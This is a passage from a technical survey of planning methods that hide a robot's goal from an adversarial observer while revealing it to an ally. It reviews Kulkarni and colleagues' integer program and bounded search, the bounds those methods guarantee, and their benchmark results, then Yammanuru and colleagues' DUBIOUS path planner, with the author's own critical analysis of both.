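Normally, each observer's belief includes the actor's real state, so the true goal always stays possible. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this fails if the adversary's sensor makes mistakes, for example by reporting a move north as horizontal. The actor can then add a constraint to the integer program that excludes the true goal from the adversary's final belief. On the grid, suppose the sensor misreports the first move of the route that goes north first. The adversary counts five vertical and four horizontal moves, which rule out both A and B.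 If (0,5) were also a candidate, the adversary would be certain of that false goal. The actor can thus deceive an observer who only counts possible goals, rather than just leave it uncertain, but has to know in advance when the sensor will fail.

### A search with preset bounds

The integer program needs separate unknowns for every state at every step and for each observer, so it becomes unmanageable on large problems. The second method adapts the single-observer search. Each node now stores two beliefs, and the search stops at the first plan that leaves at least k goals open to the adversary and at most j open to the ally. It ranks nodes by three distances:

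h = (distance from the actor's state to its goal) + (distance from the adversary's belief to the k − 1 decoys) − (distance from the ally's belief to the n − j excluded goals)

On the grid with A and B as candidates, k = 2 and j = 1, the value at the start is 9 + 9 − 9 = 9. Along any shortest route, it falls by one with each of the first six moves and by three with each of the last three, reaching −6 at B. This heuristic therefore has no flat region, unlike the single-observer legibility heuristic on the grid with a camera.

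The search takes as input which goals should remain possible from the adversary's view and which the ally should be able to rule out, whereas the integer program selects them as part of its solution. A bad choice can make the search fail even when another would have worked.

### What the bounds guarantee

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that if a plan meets the bounds, a perfectly rational adversary can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/k, a perfectly rational ally can infer it with probability at least 1/j, and the goal difference is at least (k − j)/(n − 1). They assume that the candidate goals are equally probable. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues also require the goals to be independent, as they do for a single observer.

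The assumption of equal probability matters much more for the adversary's bound than for the ally's. An ally with j goals left can guess the one it finds most probable. The largest of j probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/j, so over many journeys the ally is right at least that often, however uneven the probabilities are. An adversary with k goals left can do the same, so it is right at least 1/k of the time, and the actor can hold it to 1/k only if all k goals are equally probable.

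The bound on the adversary also fails if the adversary can run the planner. The mixed-observer search steers towards the true goal and does not pick a decoy true goal at random, so the adversary can replay it for each candidate goal. The secure procedure for a single observer would need an extra condition here. After fixing the symbols that the adversary will receive, the actor would need a plan to its real goal that produces those symbols and is also legible to the ally. Such a plan always exists on the grid with A and B, because every nine-move plan to either goal is legible to the ally, but it may not exist in other problems.

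The ally can run the planner too, and if it shares a secret with the actor, it can identify the goal even without a better sensor than the adversary's. Suppose both observers see only "vertical" or "horizontal", and the actor and its ally tossed a coin before the journey. If it came up heads, a route that starts with horizontal moves means B and one that starts with vertical moves means A. If it came up tails, the meanings are reversed. For either goal, the adversary sees each sequence half the time, so it learns nothing about the goal, while the ally knows it after one move. The goal difference would still be 0, because it counts a goal as possible if any plan for it fits the symbols.

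### Tests on six domains

Kulkarni and colleagues generated 30 random problems in each of six domains for their 2019 experiments. Three of the domains were small and had three candidate goals per problem. In Gridworld, the actor moves on an 8-by-8 grid. In Box Pushing, it has to face a box on a 5-by-5 grid and push it to the top row. In Recycling Robot, it has to collect a can on a 4-by-4 grid while monitoring its battery. The other three domains, Blocksworld (with five blocks), Logistics and Driverlog, had five candidate goals per problem.

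| Domain | What the adversary sees | What the ally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | vertical or horizontal | north-east or south-west |
| Box Pushing | a turn, or anything else | a right turn or forward move, or anything else |
| Recycling Robot | vertical, horizontal, gripper in use, or anything else | north-east, south-west, charging or picking up, staying or dropping |
| Blocksworld, Logistics, Driverlog | the type of action | the type of action and a small group of objects, one of which it involved |

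On the small domains, they compared both methods with an ordinary planner that considered only the true goal. The integer program planned over 12 steps in Gridworld and Box Pushing and 10 in Recycling Robot, and they added two steps whenever it found no solution. It produced the highest goal difference in all three domains, and the ordinary planner produced the lowest. The search was faster than the integer program and found shorter plans, but the ordinary planner was the fastest. The differences between the three methods in goal difference, plan length and running time were statistically significant.

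The integer program's higher goal difference is largely a result of how the two methods were set up. The solver had to maximise goal difference, while the search stopped at the first plan that satisfied k = 2 and j = 2. A plan that leaves two goals open to each observer satisfies these bounds with a goal difference of 0. Setting k = 3 and j = 1 would have been a harder test, because the search would have had to find a perfect plan or report failure.

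The integer program did not run at all on Blocksworld, Logistics and Driverlog. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, even without counting the states in which the robot is holding one, compared with 64 cells in Gridworld. The search averaged these results on the larger domains:

| Domain | Average goal difference | Standard deviation | Extra goals open to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
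| Logistics | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Driverlog | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

We calculated the last column by multiplying the goal difference by n − 1 = 4. On average, the adversary was left with only one or one and a half more possible goals than the ally, where the largest possible difference is four. The standard deviations are almost as large as the averages, so in a fair number of problems the two observers probably ended up with about the same information.

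Kulkarni and colleagues then compared the mixed-observer search with the single-observer methods for k-ambiguous and j-legible plans, setting k and j to 3. Each single-observer method had to meet only its own requirement, either obfuscation or legibility. Seven of the 90 problems reached the 20-minute limit, three in Logistics and four in Driverlog. The mixed-observer search achieved a higher goal difference than either method in all three domains.

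They attribute this to a guarantee that their search never returns a plan with a negative goal difference, whereas the other methods sometimes do. That explanation does not fit the sensors they describe, because in these domains the ally learns everything the adversary learns, plus something about the objects involved. If both start with the same belief, the ally's belief is always contained in the adversary's, so no method can produce a plan with a negative goal difference. The bounds of 3 and 3 do not favour large differences either. They rule out a plan that leaves two goals possible for the adversary and one for the ally, which scores 0.25, but allow one that leaves three possible for each, which scores 0. The advantage more likely comes from the heuristic, which takes both beliefs into account at every node. The comparison does show that a planner serving one observer tends to neglect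 the other.

### Observers who see part of the map

In these problems, both observers receive a symbol after every action. Robots moving through a building or a town more often meet observers who see one area clearly and nothing outside it. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), Yammanuru, Lusardi, Amato and Driggs-Campbell plan continuous paths for this case. Each observer has a region of the map that it can see and a motive between −1 for an enemy and 1 for a friend. A path's total score is:

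sum over friends of (motive × legibility) + sum over enemies of (|motive| × (1 − legibility))

Legibility is a time-weighted score that is higher when an observer assigns a high probability to the true goal early in the path. Each observer's score depends only on the part of the path that the observer sees.

When two observers see different areas, the actor can hide its goal in one area and show it in the other. Suppose an enemy on the grid sees rows 0 to 3 and a friend sees the rows above. The actor can go four cells north, then three east, then two north. The enemy sees only northward moves, so it still considers goals A and B equally likely. The friend sees the first move east and gives B a probability of 0.88.

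The solver, DUBIOUS, begins with a straight path to the goal, then repeatedly tries random variations and shifts the path towards the better ones. It has two strategies for dealing with an enemy. With the decoy strategy, the actor moves through the enemy's region as if heading for a false goal. The avoidance strategy penalises being in the enemy's region, so the actor tries to stay out of it. Yammanuru and colleagues call this second strategy "ambiguous", since an observer who sees nothing cannot favour any goal.

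The table gives legibility scores for the paper's three scenes with two observers. In the first scene, the friend's region partly overlaps the enemy's in front of the goals. In the other two, one region lies completely inside the other. We calculated the total score from the formula above.

| Scene | Path | Legibility to the friend | Legibility to the enemy | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap, motives 1 and −1 | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 | 1.00 |
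| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 | 1.25 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Friend's region inside the enemy's, motives 1 and −0.25 | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.57 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.54 |
| Enemy's region inside the friend's, motives 0.25 and −1 | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.68 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.72 |

Where the regions only partly overlap, the actor can reveal its goal in the friend's region and then either cross a corner of the enemy's region or avoid it. Avoiding it works better here because doing so doesn't make the goal less legible to the friend. The enemy's score of 0 exaggerates the effect, though, because Yammanuru and colleagues set the probability of the true goal to 0 for an observer who has seen nothing. With three equally likely goals, such an observer could still guess correctly a third of the time.

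Where one region contains the other, the friend's and the enemy's scores rise and fall together and never differ by more than about 0.01. This is the geometric equivalent of giving both observers the same sensor. The motives then determine only which observer the actor disappoints. In the second scene, the solver got even this wrong, moving the path slightly towards the decoy although the friend's motive was four times as strong as the enemy's. That path has a lower total score than the straight line.

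When a single friend had only a partial view, legibility improved very little, from 0.440 for the straight line to 0.452. The path that would have been most legible to an observer who saw the whole map scored only 0.333, because it bent away from the region the friend could see. Against a single enemy, the decoy strategy lowered the score from 0.440 to 0.266, and avoidance again brought it to 0.

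Avoidance does not work when the actor cannot go around the enemy's region. In the scene with the goals in opposite directions, for example, only the decoy strategy hides the goal. Midway along that path, the enemy is almost certain of the false goal, and it changes its mind only near the 30th of the 40 points.

Yammanuru and colleagues list many limits. Their map has no obstacles, and the observers stand still. The actor knows in advance where each observer can see and what that observer's motive is. The solver needs careful tuning and produces increasingly extreme paths if it runs for too long. It cannot work out how long the actor should stay in view. They add that an enemy who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it, and suggest that the actor vary its decoys or switch between the two strategies.

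They also leave open what happens when observers talk to each other. On the grid, an adversary who overheard the ally's reports could follow every move to B. A move that is both "vertical" and "north-east" can only be north, and the other three combinations identify the other three directions.
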